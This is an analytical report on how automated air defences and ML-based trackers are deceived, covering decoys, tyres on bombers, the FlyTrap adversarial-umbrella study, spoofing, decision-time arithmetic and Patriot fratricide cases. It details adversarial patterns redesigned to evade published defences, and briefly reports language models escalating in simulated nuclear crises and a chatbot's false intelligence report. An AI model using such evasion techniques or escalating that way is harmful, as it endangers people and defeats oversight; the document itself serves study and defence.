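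Russia has also made real Shaheds look more dangerous than they are. In Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, says that some now carry fake air-to-air missiles to intimidate Ukrainian pilots and attract interceptor crews. The bluff is plausible because at least one Shahed carried a real missile in late 2025.

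According to an analysis quoted by Espreso, cheap decoys can now mimic the sound, appearance, heat or radar signals of real targets. Extra sensors may therefore help less than they would if the decoys imitated only a radar echo. Imitating all four signals at once would still be harder than imitating any one of them, especially on a small foam aircraft.

### A real target missed

At Engels-2, Russia also tried to hide the real bombers. Satellite photographs from late August 2023 show car tyres spread over the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95. Some observers thought the tyres were crude armour against small drones. The War Zone argued that they were more likely a defence against image-matching seekers, which compare what a missile sees with stored images of targets. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow missiles, which find their targets this way using heat images, and had begun firing a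 version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly has a similar seeker. Tyres break up the aircraft's outline and its pattern of light and dark, so the match may be too weak for the seeker to accept.

In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said at a public discussion that when tyres are placed on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer-vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She called this a "classic unclassified example", according to CSIS's transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. The War Zone took her remarks as confirmation of its theory about the tyres.

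Her remark is good evidence that American officials knew about this weakness in recognition software, but it doesn't establish that the tyres ever saved a bomber. She did not name Russia in that passage or mention a missile that had missed. She was discussing software that sifts through large amounts of imagery. Such software learns from examples, whereas the seekers that The War Zone describes match stored images, so a trick that defeats one may not defeat the other.

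Tyres on their wings did not save the bombers that Ukraine hit in Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, when it launched small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* attributes this to how Ukraine carried out the attack. People steered many of the drones by video, and a person has little trouble recognising a bomber with tyres on it. The raid is therefore almost no evidence of whether tyres work against a missile that has to recognise the aircraft by itself.

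Russia repainted warships in the Black Sea at about the time Ukraine began using Storm Shadow missiles. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* infers that the navy blacked out large parts of each ship with heat-suppressing paint so that a missile's seeker could not match the ship's silhouette to one in its library. Here too, photographs show the countermeasure but not whether it works.

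Paul Scharre describes the best-known physical test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent several days training a detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to touch the system without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself with branches from a fir tree.

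This anecdote concerns one prototype, and today's software would probably do better. It is still useful because the Marines knew nothing about the system's internals and only guessed, correctly, that it had learned what a walking person looks like. A human guard would have found a moving cardboard box more suspicious than a person on foot, but the software had no category for such a threat. The engineers needed the Marines to find this gap, whereas anyone can see the gap below Phalanx's minimum speed by reading the rule.

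### A friend or civilian taken for an enemy

Modern military identification friend or foe (IFF) systems encrypt their questions and answers, so an enemy without the key will struggle to produce a valid answer. Blocking a friendly aircraft's answer is much easier, because a jammer only has to drown out the question or the answer, which doesn't require the key.

The effect of jamming depends on the rule the crew has chosen. If the weapon fires on every fast, approaching aircraft that fails to answer, jamming turns friendly aircraft into targets. If it fires only when it detects a positive sign of hostility, jamming won't make it shoot down a friendly aircraft, but an enemy can get through by giving no such sign. The deception exploits what the weapon does when information is missing, and neither rule is safe in every situation.

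Airliners present a different problem because their transponders transmit without encryption, so that any air traffic controller can read them, and anyone with suitable equipment can imitate one. An attacker can pass as an airliner if a defence always trusts these signals, but a defence that ignores them loses one of the best ways of recognising a real one. A crew can compare the signal with published routes and with the aircraft's height and speed, but this takes time and works poorly when an airliner has strayed from its route.

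Recognition software can also mistake a friendly drone for a similar enemy one, and even ordinary clutter can be confusing. At the CSIS event, Moore said the airspace over Washington is full of balloons, rubbish bags and airliners, and a defence has to pick out the one object with an unusual course and speed. However, harmless objects can also move in unusual ways.

There is less evidence of enemies deliberately tricking a weapon into attacking friendly or civilian aircraft than of them causing the other errors. The well-documented shootdowns of such aircraft arose mostly from equipment faults and human misjudgement rather than enemy deception, but they show that the error is possible.

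### A wrong position

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them with fake ones.

Welsch (2026), in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, reports that Ukraine has used an electronic-warfare system called Lima in the field to make the Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile, miss its targets "by a wide margin". Welsch gives no success rate. A diverted missile may land in an empty field or a village.

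False position data can mislead both defences and weapons that hunt for targets. Suppose that a loitering munition like Harpy relied entirely on satellite navigation, and a false signal shifted its calculated position by 10 kilometres. It would search an area 10 kilometres away from the one its crew had approved, while its software recorded that it had stayed inside the boundary. Its target recognition would be unaffected. Similarly, if a mobile radar miscalculates its own location, every track it shares with other units will be off by the same amount.

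Camera systems can also get positions wrong. *FlyTrap*, a study from the University of California, Irvine, deals with consumer drones that follow and film a person. Tracking software draws a box around the person in each video frame, and a separate program controls the drone's distance by keeping the box the same size. If the box shrinks, the program treats the person as having moved away and flies the drone closer.

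In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed umbrellas with patterns that make a drone's tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the whole person. If the box is half as tall as it should be, the drone flies forward until the box is back to its original height, which happens at half the original distance. A fixed pattern usually pulls the drone only part of the way, so some of the patterns made the tracker draw its box around a smaller and smaller area as the drone approached.

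The team tested the idea in three stages, and they provide different kinds of evidence:

| Test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four known tracking models on recorded video | The software processed recordings and controlled nothing | Average score of 53.6%, against 36.0% for a printed photo of the person |
| The same four models on a purpose-built drone | An experimenter carried the drone by hand | Within 9 m in every run. Within 0.5 m in every run with the two progressive patterns, and in none with the others |
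| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 10 free flights, starting 12 m away | 6 flights came within 9 m, 3 within 6 m, none crashed |
| DJI Neo | 10 free flights, starting about 2 m away | 6 crashes |
| HoverAir X1 | 10 free flights, starting about 2 m away | 8 crashes |

The score in the first row is the percentage of frames in which the box shrank far enough, stayed inside the umbrella and kept a high enough confidence value, averaged over strict and lenient thresholds. When neither the person nor the place had been used to create the pattern, the score fell to 34.0 percent, still well above the 12.6 percent for a photo.

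The "100%" result in the second test is weaker than it sounds. The experimenter walked the drone forward until the box regained its original size, so the test left out wind, momentum and any safety features a finished product has. The runs also started between 6 and 12 metres away, so some began inside the 9-metre limit that counted as success. The figure for 0.5 metres is more informative because every run began at least 6 metres away.

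The free flights are the strongest evidence, since the team had no inside knowledge of how the three drones worked. But each drone made only ten of these flights, and only one of the printed umbrellas fooled the drones. The more expensive Mini 4 Pro never crashed, and Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks its tracking in ways the two lighter models do not. UC Irvine (2026) says the team informed both manufacturers of the weakness.

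A pattern on the target moved the filming drone's tracking box while the software's confidence stayed high. This finding may also apply to interceptors, in which case a weapon that checked only the confidence value would not have detected the error. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Pulling an interceptor closer would be pointless because it is already heading for its target, and a Shahed flying at night looks very different on camera from a person in a car park.

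### Forging a signal and suppressing one

An attacker who suppresses a signal doesn't need to know much about the weapon's test. Noise can blind a radar, and smoke can blind a camera. But the loss is usually obvious. A jammed radar shows interference, and a drone that has lost its target can search for it again or prompt its operator to select it. Xie and colleagues give this as their reason for not simply making the drone lose track of the person.

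Forgery requires more knowledge because the false signal has to pass every check the weapon applies, and keep passing as the weapon moves and takes new measurements. A false radar track that jumps several kilometres between scans will fail, as will a decoy that flies much too slowly. But if a forgery succeeds, the weapon continues as normal, with nothing to prompt it to switch sensors or request help, and the attacker may be able to influence where it goes or what it fires at.

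Protecting a weapon against jamming can make it more vulnerable to visual deception. Designers often counter jamming by making a weapon less dependent on radio. Welsch reports that Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drone can keep tracking its target after it loses contact with its operator in the final approach. The War Zone points out that image-matching seekers are immune to radio jamming. Both the drone and these seekers then depend on the target's appearance, which paint and tyres can change and decoys can imitate. Losing the radio link also removes the operator, who might have recognised a decoy.

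Measures against forgery can still leave a weapon without usable signals. Encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF), for example, can still be jammed. A navigation receiver that rejects every suspicious signal is harder to mislead, but an attacker who contaminates the real signals may cause it to reject those too, leaving it without a position, just as jamming would.

Choosing a detection threshold for a single camera involves the same conflict. Suppose a seeker scores each object from 0 to 1 by its resemblance to a stored image of a bomber. An uncovered bomber scores 0.9, a painted outline 0.7, and a bomber under tyres 0.6 (the numbers are invented). With a threshold of 0.8, the seeker rejects the painting but also misses the bomber under tyres. If the designers lower the threshold to 0.5, the seeker detects both bombers but accepts the painting too. No threshold separates both bombers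 from the painting, so the designers need a better measurement, such as one that distinguishes a flat shape from a solid one.

An attacker can also feed a forged signal to one sensor and suppress another that would have exposed the forgery. A second sensor helps only if the attacker can neither blind it nor fool it with the same trick.

### Defences built into recognition software

Some defences check for inconsistencies. Even if a single video frame is convincing, the sequence may not be, or a second program may give a different result from the first. Xie and colleagues tested three published defences of this kind against the umbrellas, and then against patterns they had redesigned to evade such checks.

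| Defence | What it checks | Alarms on the original attack | Alarms on the redesigned attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | Whether the box has moved like a pedestrian over the last ten frames | 60.7% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| VOGUES | Whether a second detector agrees with the tracker, and whether the person's pose makes sense | 88.8% | 52.4% | 3.7% with no umbrella, 66.3% with an ordinary one |
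| VisionGuard | Whether the drone's own movement fits a prediction | Not reported separately | None at any setting tried | Some, even during normal tracking |

PercepGuard worked fairly well until somebody designed a pattern to evade it. VOGUES still raised the alarm about half the time, but it did so even more often when the person held an ordinary umbrella. If an operator already knows there is an umbrella in the picture, an alarm is therefore slight evidence that the umbrella is harmless. A defence with these alarm rates would either interrupt the drone constantly or lead its operator to ignore the warnings.

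These results also have limits. The first two defences were tested on recorded video, and VisionGuard was tested only in simulation, on one attack sequence and one ordinary sequence. The team had to rebuild a part of VOGUES that its developers had not released, and adapt it from tracking many objects to tracking one, so the original might have performed better. The people testing the defences were also trying to beat them, so the tests show what a well-informed attacker can do but don't measure how often a typical attacker would succeed.

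Other defences change the recognition model itself. In adversarial training, developers include deceptive images in the training data so that the model learns to label them correctly. Certified methods guarantee mathematically that the output will stay within certain limits if the input changes by no more than a stated amount. According to Xie and colleagues, both mainly address the mislabelling of objects, and they know of no version designed for this kind of tracker. A method made for trackers cleans up each image before the tracker processes it, but the team considers it too slow for a drone in flight. A slow defence can cause the failure it was meant to prevent, because a target moves further between frames and is easier to lose when the tracker handles fewer frames per second.

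Moore wanted to counter the tyres by retraining models faster. Troops would label new images themselves when an enemy changed its appearance, then use them to update the model. If an update took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who chaired the discussion, cited a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics change that often. Central Command was about to test the idea with five companies, chosen from about 100 applicants. The main aim was to see whether its users could work with the companies' software without help from the engineers.

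Retraining is probably the most practical defence against a known trick, but it can't help the first time a trick is used. Somebody also has to realise that the model has failed before they can collect examples, which is easier for analysts who can return to yesterday's satellite photographs than for a crew whose interceptor has already exploded. Retraining can also introduce errors. Software trained to expect irregular dark patches on a bomber's wings may become more likely to mistake a poor copy for a real bomber.

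Better recognition makes some kinds of deception harder. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024, as quoted by The War Zone, that an inflatable F-35 fighter would no longer convince anyone. A good decoy would also have to imitate the aircraft's signals and the daily activity around it. That is hard for an air force simulating a working base for weeks, but a Gerbera decoy drone only has to fool a radar until someone fires at it.

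## Why is deception harder to catch when time is short?

A foam decoy drone may fool a defence that has only ten seconds to decide, even if a minute's study through a good camera would expose it. The worked examples use simple arithmetic to estimate roughly how many seconds a defence has and how sure it can become in that time. Their figures are illustrative, not measurements of any real weapon.

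### The veto window

The veto window can't be longer than the time the target takes to fly from where the sensor first detects it to where a shot would come too late. The computer also needs some of that time to form a track, and the weapon needs some to act on an order:

**veto window = (detection distance − distance of the last useful shot) ÷ speed − time to form a track − time to act**

At sea, the curve of the Earth often limits how far away a radar can detect a low-flying missile. A standard approximation for this distance in kilometres is 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the missile's heights in metres. If the radar is 20 metres up and the missile is 5 metres above the waves, that gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 kilometres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the distance in about 92 seconds, and one flying at 850 metres per second in about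 32.

Suppose the last useful shot comes when the missile is 2 kilometres away, the radar takes 6 seconds to form and label a track, and the gun takes 4 seconds to respond to an order.

| Time left (illustrative) | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 92 s | 32 s |
| From the horizon to the last useful shot | 85 s | 30 s |
| After forming a track | 79 s | 24 s |
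| After allowing for the gun's response | 75 s | 20 s |

The second missile is less than three times as fast as the first, but it leaves the operator barely a quarter as much time to veto, because the radar and the gun take the same ten seconds in both cases. The operator gets the full 20 seconds only if the weapon waits until the last useful moment to fire. A weapon that fires earlier, to allow for a second attempt, leaves less time.

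Raising the radar from 20 to 40 metres on a taller mast moves the horizon out to about 35 kilometres, which adds only 9 seconds of warning against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could in principle detect the same missile at about 235 kilometres, more than four and a half minutes before it reaches the ship.

A slow target can also leave little time. Grigoraș and Mușat (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into C-UAS Systems to Match the Modern Warfare Advancements*, point out that attackers use terrain to delay radar detection. Suppose a drone flying at 50 metres per second appears from behind a ridge 2 kilometres away, and the last useful shot is at 500 metres. After subtracting the same ten seconds, the operator has 20 seconds, as with the supersonic missile.

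### Twenty drones in a minute

The formula describes one target. In a saturation attack, which involves more objects than the defence can handle one by one, the operator has to divide the time among them.

Suppose 20 drones arrive within 60 seconds and an operator needs 10 seconds to check each one. The operator can check six, assuming no pauses or difficult cases. If the weapon needs approval for every shot, the other 14 drones get through unopposed. A weapon that fires unless the operator intervenes would stop more drones, but it would attack those 14 without review.

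If one of the 20 is a friendly drone and nothing on the screen distinguishes it, there is a 30 percent chance that it is among the six that are checked. If 40 percent of the 20 are decoys, the share analysts estimated for Russian launches in December 2025, an average of more than two of the six checks would be used on decoys.

Checking all 20 drones takes 200 seconds of work, so the defence would need four operators who divided them perfectly. The attacker could offset the extra operators by sending more drones.

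In a paper from Romania's Land Forces Academy, Grigoraș and Mușat describe the same bottleneck in real counter-drone systems. Operators examine each radar track by hand and activate weapons one at a time, while also following friendly aircraft and coordinating the rest of the battle. Grigoraș and Mușat say that even the US Army's Forward Area Air Defense system works this way. They give no timings, so their paper supports the claim that the bottleneck exists but not the figure of ten seconds.

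### How sure is sure enough?

A defence can't wait for certainty, so it needs a rule for acting on a probability. Let *p* be the probability that a track is hostile, C_wrong the cost of a wrongful shot, and C_miss the cost of letting an attack through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_wrong, because the shot is a mistake only if the track is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Firing is therefore the better choice when:

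**p > C_wrong ÷ (C_wrong + C_miss)**

If a wrongful shot and a missed attack are equally bad, the threshold for firing is a 50 percent probability of attack. It rises to 90 percent if a wrongful shot is nine times as bad as a missed attack, and falls to 10 percent if a missed attack is nine times as bad as a wrongful shot. A warship in an empty ocean, where a false alarm probably means firing at a bird, should shoot on fairly slight suspicion, but it should not do so beside an airline route.

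A Phalanx gun's crew doesn't enter these costs directly, but it accepts some balance between the two mistakes when it chooses a minimum speed or decides whether silence on IFF counts against an aircraft. People may also disagree about the costs. A ship's crew and an airliner's passengers would probably choose different thresholds.

The rule assumes that a shot always stops a real attacker. If shots work only half the time and the two possible errors are equally harmful, the threshold for firing rises from 50 to 67 percent. The rule also assumes that the system can't wait, which is true only when the veto window has almost closed.

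### Why a good sensor can usually be wrong

Suppose a sensor raises an alarm for 99 percent of hostile tracks and for only 1 percent of harmless ones. It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is 99 percent likely to be right. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that this also depends on how common hostile tracks are:

**chance that an alarm is right = (0.99 × share hostile) ÷ (0.99 × share hostile + 0.01 × share harmless)**

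If one track in 1,000 is hostile, and a sensor flags 99 percent of hostile tracks and 1 percent of harmless ones, only about 9 percent of the flagged tracks are hostile. Out of 100,000 tracks, the sensor flags 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so false alarms outnumber real ones by about ten to one.

A second sensor with the same error rates can reduce false alarms to a manageable number if its errors are independent, meaning that a harmless object that fools the first sensor is no more likely than any other harmless object to fool the second. Only about ten harmless tracks would then trigger both.

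| Evidence, out of 100,000 tracks (illustrative) | Hostile tracks flagged | Harmless tracks flagged | Chance that a flagged track is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two sensors agree, errors independent | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| Two sensors agree, one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also fools the second | 98 | 109 | 47% |
| Two sensors agree, every false alarm fools both | 98 | 999 | 9% |

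If both kinds of error are equally harmful, two independent sensors that agree easily clear the 50 percent threshold, but they fall below it when just a tenth of their false alarms share a cause. A single deception that fools both sensors removes all the benefit of having the second one. In each case, the operator's screen shows the same agreement between two sensors.

Accidental errors in different sensors are often close to independent, but an attacker can design one decoy to fool both a radar and a camera. Two radars can also agree because both received the same false track over a shared network, in which case there was only one observation.

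The 1 percent rate also may not apply to an enemy's decoys, because engineers would normally measure it on birds, clutter and ordinary aircraft. The rate could be close to 100 percent for an object built to trigger the sensor.

The share of hostile tracks matters just as much. If half the tracks in a raid are hostile, an alarm from one sensor is 99 percent likely to be right, and a second sensor adds little. If a false report convinces the crew that such a raid has begun when only one track in 1,000 is hostile, they will treat each alarm as 99 percent likely to be right when the true figure is 9 percent, even though nobody has tampered with the sensor.

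### What waiting buys

With a few more seconds, a radar can collect more observations, a controller can call an unidentified aircraft on the radio, or an operator can point a camera at it. Ten more radar echoes may expose a false track that moves impossibly, but they do little to distinguish an attack drone from a solid decoy that flies exactly like one. A pilot's reply identifies the aircraft, but silence, as with IFF, is weak evidence of hostility. A camera helps because it measures something the radar doesn't.

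Waiting usually means losing a chance to shoot. Suppose the first sensor raises 1,000 alarms, 90 of them for real attackers, and each attempt to shoot down an attacker succeeds 70 percent of the time. A defence that fires at once has time for two attempts, but waiting for a second, independent sensor leaves time for only one.

| Policy, per 1,000 alarms (illustrative) | Harmless objects attacked | Attackers that get through |
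|---|---|---|
| Fire at once | 910 | 8 |
| Wait, then fire if the second sensor agrees | 9 | 28 |
| Never fire | 0 | 90 |

Waiting spares about 900 harmless objects and lets about 20 more attackers through. Firing at once is better only if one successful attack is more than about 46 times as bad as one wrongful shot. That could well be true if the attackers are targeting a crowded warship and the harmless objects are birds, but it is very hard to defend if the harmless objects are passenger aircraft.

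If an attack appears late enough, the defence has no time to check the first alarm. It has to fire on that alarm or not fire at all, even though a few more seconds would have shown which was right. Flying low, flying fast and arriving in large numbers all leave the defence less time, so an attacker may gain from urgency even without a better decoy.

A poor forgery is also more likely to succeed when there is less time to detect it. Suppose each radar scan has a 5 percent chance of exposing a false track, independently of the others. The track has an 86 percent chance of surviving three scans but only a 21 percent chance of surviving 30. Time pressure also makes it easier to trick a defence into shooting at its own side, because a friendly aircraft only has to look hostile until the time to engage runs out.

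### The argument from speed

Military commanders argue instead that if people don't have time to check every drone, the defence has to work without them. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted systems that identify a threat, pick the right interceptor and defeat the threat. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said, according to Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He expects swarms to become large enough to overwhelm current defences.

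The argument from numbers is strong. If an operator can check only six of 20 drones, requiring their approval for every shot would let the other 14 through. The argument from precedent is weaker. Defense One cites Phalanx as proof that such defences are not new, but notes that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a disaster among bystanders. The Marine Corps' newer MADIS system, which combines radar and cameras with a jammer, missiles and a 30 mm gun, can also work from a vehicle on land. In March 2025 the defence company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make it more autonomous. A wrongful shot does more harm over a town than over the sea, so the defence should be more certain before it fires, and acting faster does not make it more certain.

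One reply is that only some of the steps need to be faster. Grigoraș and Mușat want AI to suggest which tracks are hostile and a person to keep the final authority over identification. Once the person has confirmed a target, the machine would choose the weapon, fire, check the result and fire again if necessary. The person would therefore control the step where deception does its damage. They also would not have to decide in the last few seconds, at least when the target is a slow drone that the radar has followed for several minutes.

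But it doesn't remove the bottleneck the paper describes, because somebody still has to judge every track. To cover all 20 drones in a minute, the operator would have to cut each check from ten seconds to three. Three seconds is probably enough to read the machine's label, but not to look for evidence against it. Grigoraș and Mușat also describe the automated part as "completely free of human error", overlooking the people who write its rules and confirm its targets. They would allow full autonomy where the threat is severe or the risk from firing is small. The second condition fits the firing rule well, but the first is more dangerous, since a deceived system may report a severe threat that isn't there.

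In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) prefer "management by consent", with a human in the loop, to "management by exception", with a human on the loop, except when almost no time remains. They argue that a person whose consent is required stays mentally engaged.

Cowen and Williams also warn about automation that hides a growing problem. An uncrewed boat with seaweed around its propeller can hold its speed by increasing engine power, and its supervisor may notice nothing until the engine reaches its limit and the system suddenly fails. They want the display to show this compensation as it happens. A similar warning could help operators catch deception. If a defence's navigation receiver drifts away from its other instruments over ten minutes, an operator who sees the drift early has minutes rather than seconds to investigate. Cowen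 worked as a director of human factors engineering at a contractor, so he had a professional interest in better displays, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority.

Faster machines can also give people more time. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that recognizing a nuclear launch sooner could give leaders longer to think. The same applies to the ship. If the computer forms a track in 2 seconds instead of 6, the veto window against the faster missile grows from 20 seconds to 24. The operator benefits only if the commander leaves those four seconds for the veto instead of using them to fire earlier.

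Defense One reports that Gainey considers additional sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy. All three could help defenders catch a deception, particularly if the new sensors don't share the old ones' weaknesses.

### Could two automated forces set each other off?

A common worry is that a mistaken shot could lead to harm beyond whatever the weapon hits. Suppose one side's automated defence takes a harmless object for an attack and fires on an enemy ship. The enemy's sensors detect real shots, and its weapons correctly follow their own rules and fire back. The first side's sensors now detect real shots too, which seem to confirm the original alarm, so the exchange can continue without any further deception.

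*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this a "flash war", by analogy with the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and amplified an ordinary market movement. The Dow Jones lost nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour (Keating, 2026, *How AI could make wars go nuclear*). The crash is evidence that automated systems can produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But the algorithms were trading in the same market, where each sale immediately became information for the others. Two air defences are connected in this way only if each can hit something that triggers the other, and a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles gives the other side nothing to retaliate for.

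A paper published on The Forge, an Australian defence website, adds that a machine's error is hard to tell from a deliberate attack. This may be the strongest part of the argument, because a government that has lost a ship may not believe that software fired by mistake.

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) provides some support with a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. This suggests that a side might give up control on purpose, because a threat is more credible if nobody can call it off. RAND presents the work as exploratory, and a single game can show that people find such a sequence plausible, but not how likely it is.

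Keating took part in a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution in which his team played Chinese military leaders. They could switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of all their ships and had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests. They required a human order before it fired, but it malfunctioned, killed Americans and brought the two countries close to war. The organisers seem to have scripted the malfunction, so it isn't evidence that such a system would misfire. Every group's decision to keep a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, is more informative, although the players made it in a conference room and not with a missile 20 seconds away.

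In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran games in which three language models, instead of people, played opposing leaders in nuclear crises. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended scenarios but escalated sharply when it faced an explicit deadline. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. The games are also poor evidence about air defences, which don't use a language model's reasoning to decide whether a track matches a rule.

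Real events have shown only parts of this chain. In 1983 the Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* argues that if an AI had been in control, it might have started a nuclear war. That may be true, but the incident involved only one automated system, and a person stopped the alarm from going further.

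A more recent false alarm came in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, when an American intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* explains that an analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and details of the ship's manifest, and that it misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write the report, but this was not an independent check because it started from the first mistake. American aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the error. No automated weapon was involved, but the episode shows how important it is to have time for a second look.

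Accidents between the same powers have also ended without a wider fight. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes how a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, and how Russian pilots later forced an American drone into the Black Sea. In both cases, people had time to decide what to do next. Defenders of the flash-war argument can reply that automation would remove that time.

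Horowitz finds plausible arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence that could settle the question for nuclear forces. He doubts that armed forces would willingly give up control over escalation, since they want weapons that work and leaders want to keep their options open. But *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an earlier paper by Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, argues that a country afraid of losing a fast conventional war may escalate sooner.

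There is no well-documented case of two automated forces setting each other off, so the argument that they could rests mainly on analogy and war games. It is still credible, because false alarms and mistaken shots do happen. But weapons take time to reach their targets, whereas share prices can change almost instantly. A missile flying at 300 metres per second takes more than five minutes to cross 100 kilometres, which may be long enough for somebody to switch the system off or telephone the other side. Between ships 5 kilometres apart, it takes 17 seconds. The risk is greatest where opposing forces operate at close range and their automatic settings allow them to fire on ships and crewed aircraft as well as on missiles.

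## What went wrong when air defences misjudged their targets?

Air defences have fired by mistake on friendly jets, an airliner, a cloud of metal strips and, reportedly, machine-gun bullets. Official inquiries into the deadliest cases recorded what the operators saw, how long they had to decide and which safeguards failed. None of the published explanations involves target recognition based on machine learning. Where software misjudged a target, it was applying rules written by people.

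| Incident | Mistaken for | Who released the weapon | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | A fighter diving to attack | The ship's captain | 290 killed |
| USS Missouri, 1991 | A missile (in fact chaff) | A Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Rounds hit a friendly battleship |
| British Tornado, 2003 | A missile that homes in on radars | A Patriot crew | 2 killed |
| US Patriot battery, 2003 | An enemy air-defence battery | The pilot of a US F-16 | Radar damaged |
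| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Accounts differ: an order to launch, or an automatic launch nobody intended | 1 killed |
| Iron Dome, 2018 | Rockets (reportedly machine-gun fire) | Unclear | Interceptors wasted |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | An anti-ship missile | The ship's captain | Jet lost, no deaths |
| Three US F-15Es, 2026 | Not public | Kuwaiti forces, but accounts differ on which | Jets lost, no deaths |

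### Patriot's two modes

Three of these incidents involved Patriot, the US Army's truck-mounted air-defence system, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew sits. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but the system fires only when an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can call off a missile in flight.

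Hawley is a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. One of the contractor's engineers told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard needed little more than a person's approval, which made sense because there were few harmless objects it could confuse with a warhead and a single miss could destroy a city. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gives operators few ways to influence the computer's choices other than leaving that mode.

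When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because an operator cannot take part in every step of a ballistic missile engagement. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army considered the results a triumph and came to rely on the mode.

Patriot's task was even narrower in 2003. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its crews were to stop ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The system mistook each of the two jets it shot down for one of these types of missile, so an instruction not to fire at aircraft would not have saved either.

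### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado over Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British Board of Inquiry, which had access to the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

The Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The track now met every criterion, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 5,500 metres and killed the pilot and navigator.

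In the British account, then, people released the weapon. The computer supplied the label, and the crew accepted it.

Patriot mislabelled the jet as an anti-radiation missile because its classification criteria were too broad. It identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so a jet descending to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and fitted to the known threat from Iraq.

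The board concluded that an encrypted (Mode 4) IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. But the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning, and there is no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The ground crew had tested it before engine start, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported nothing wrong. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

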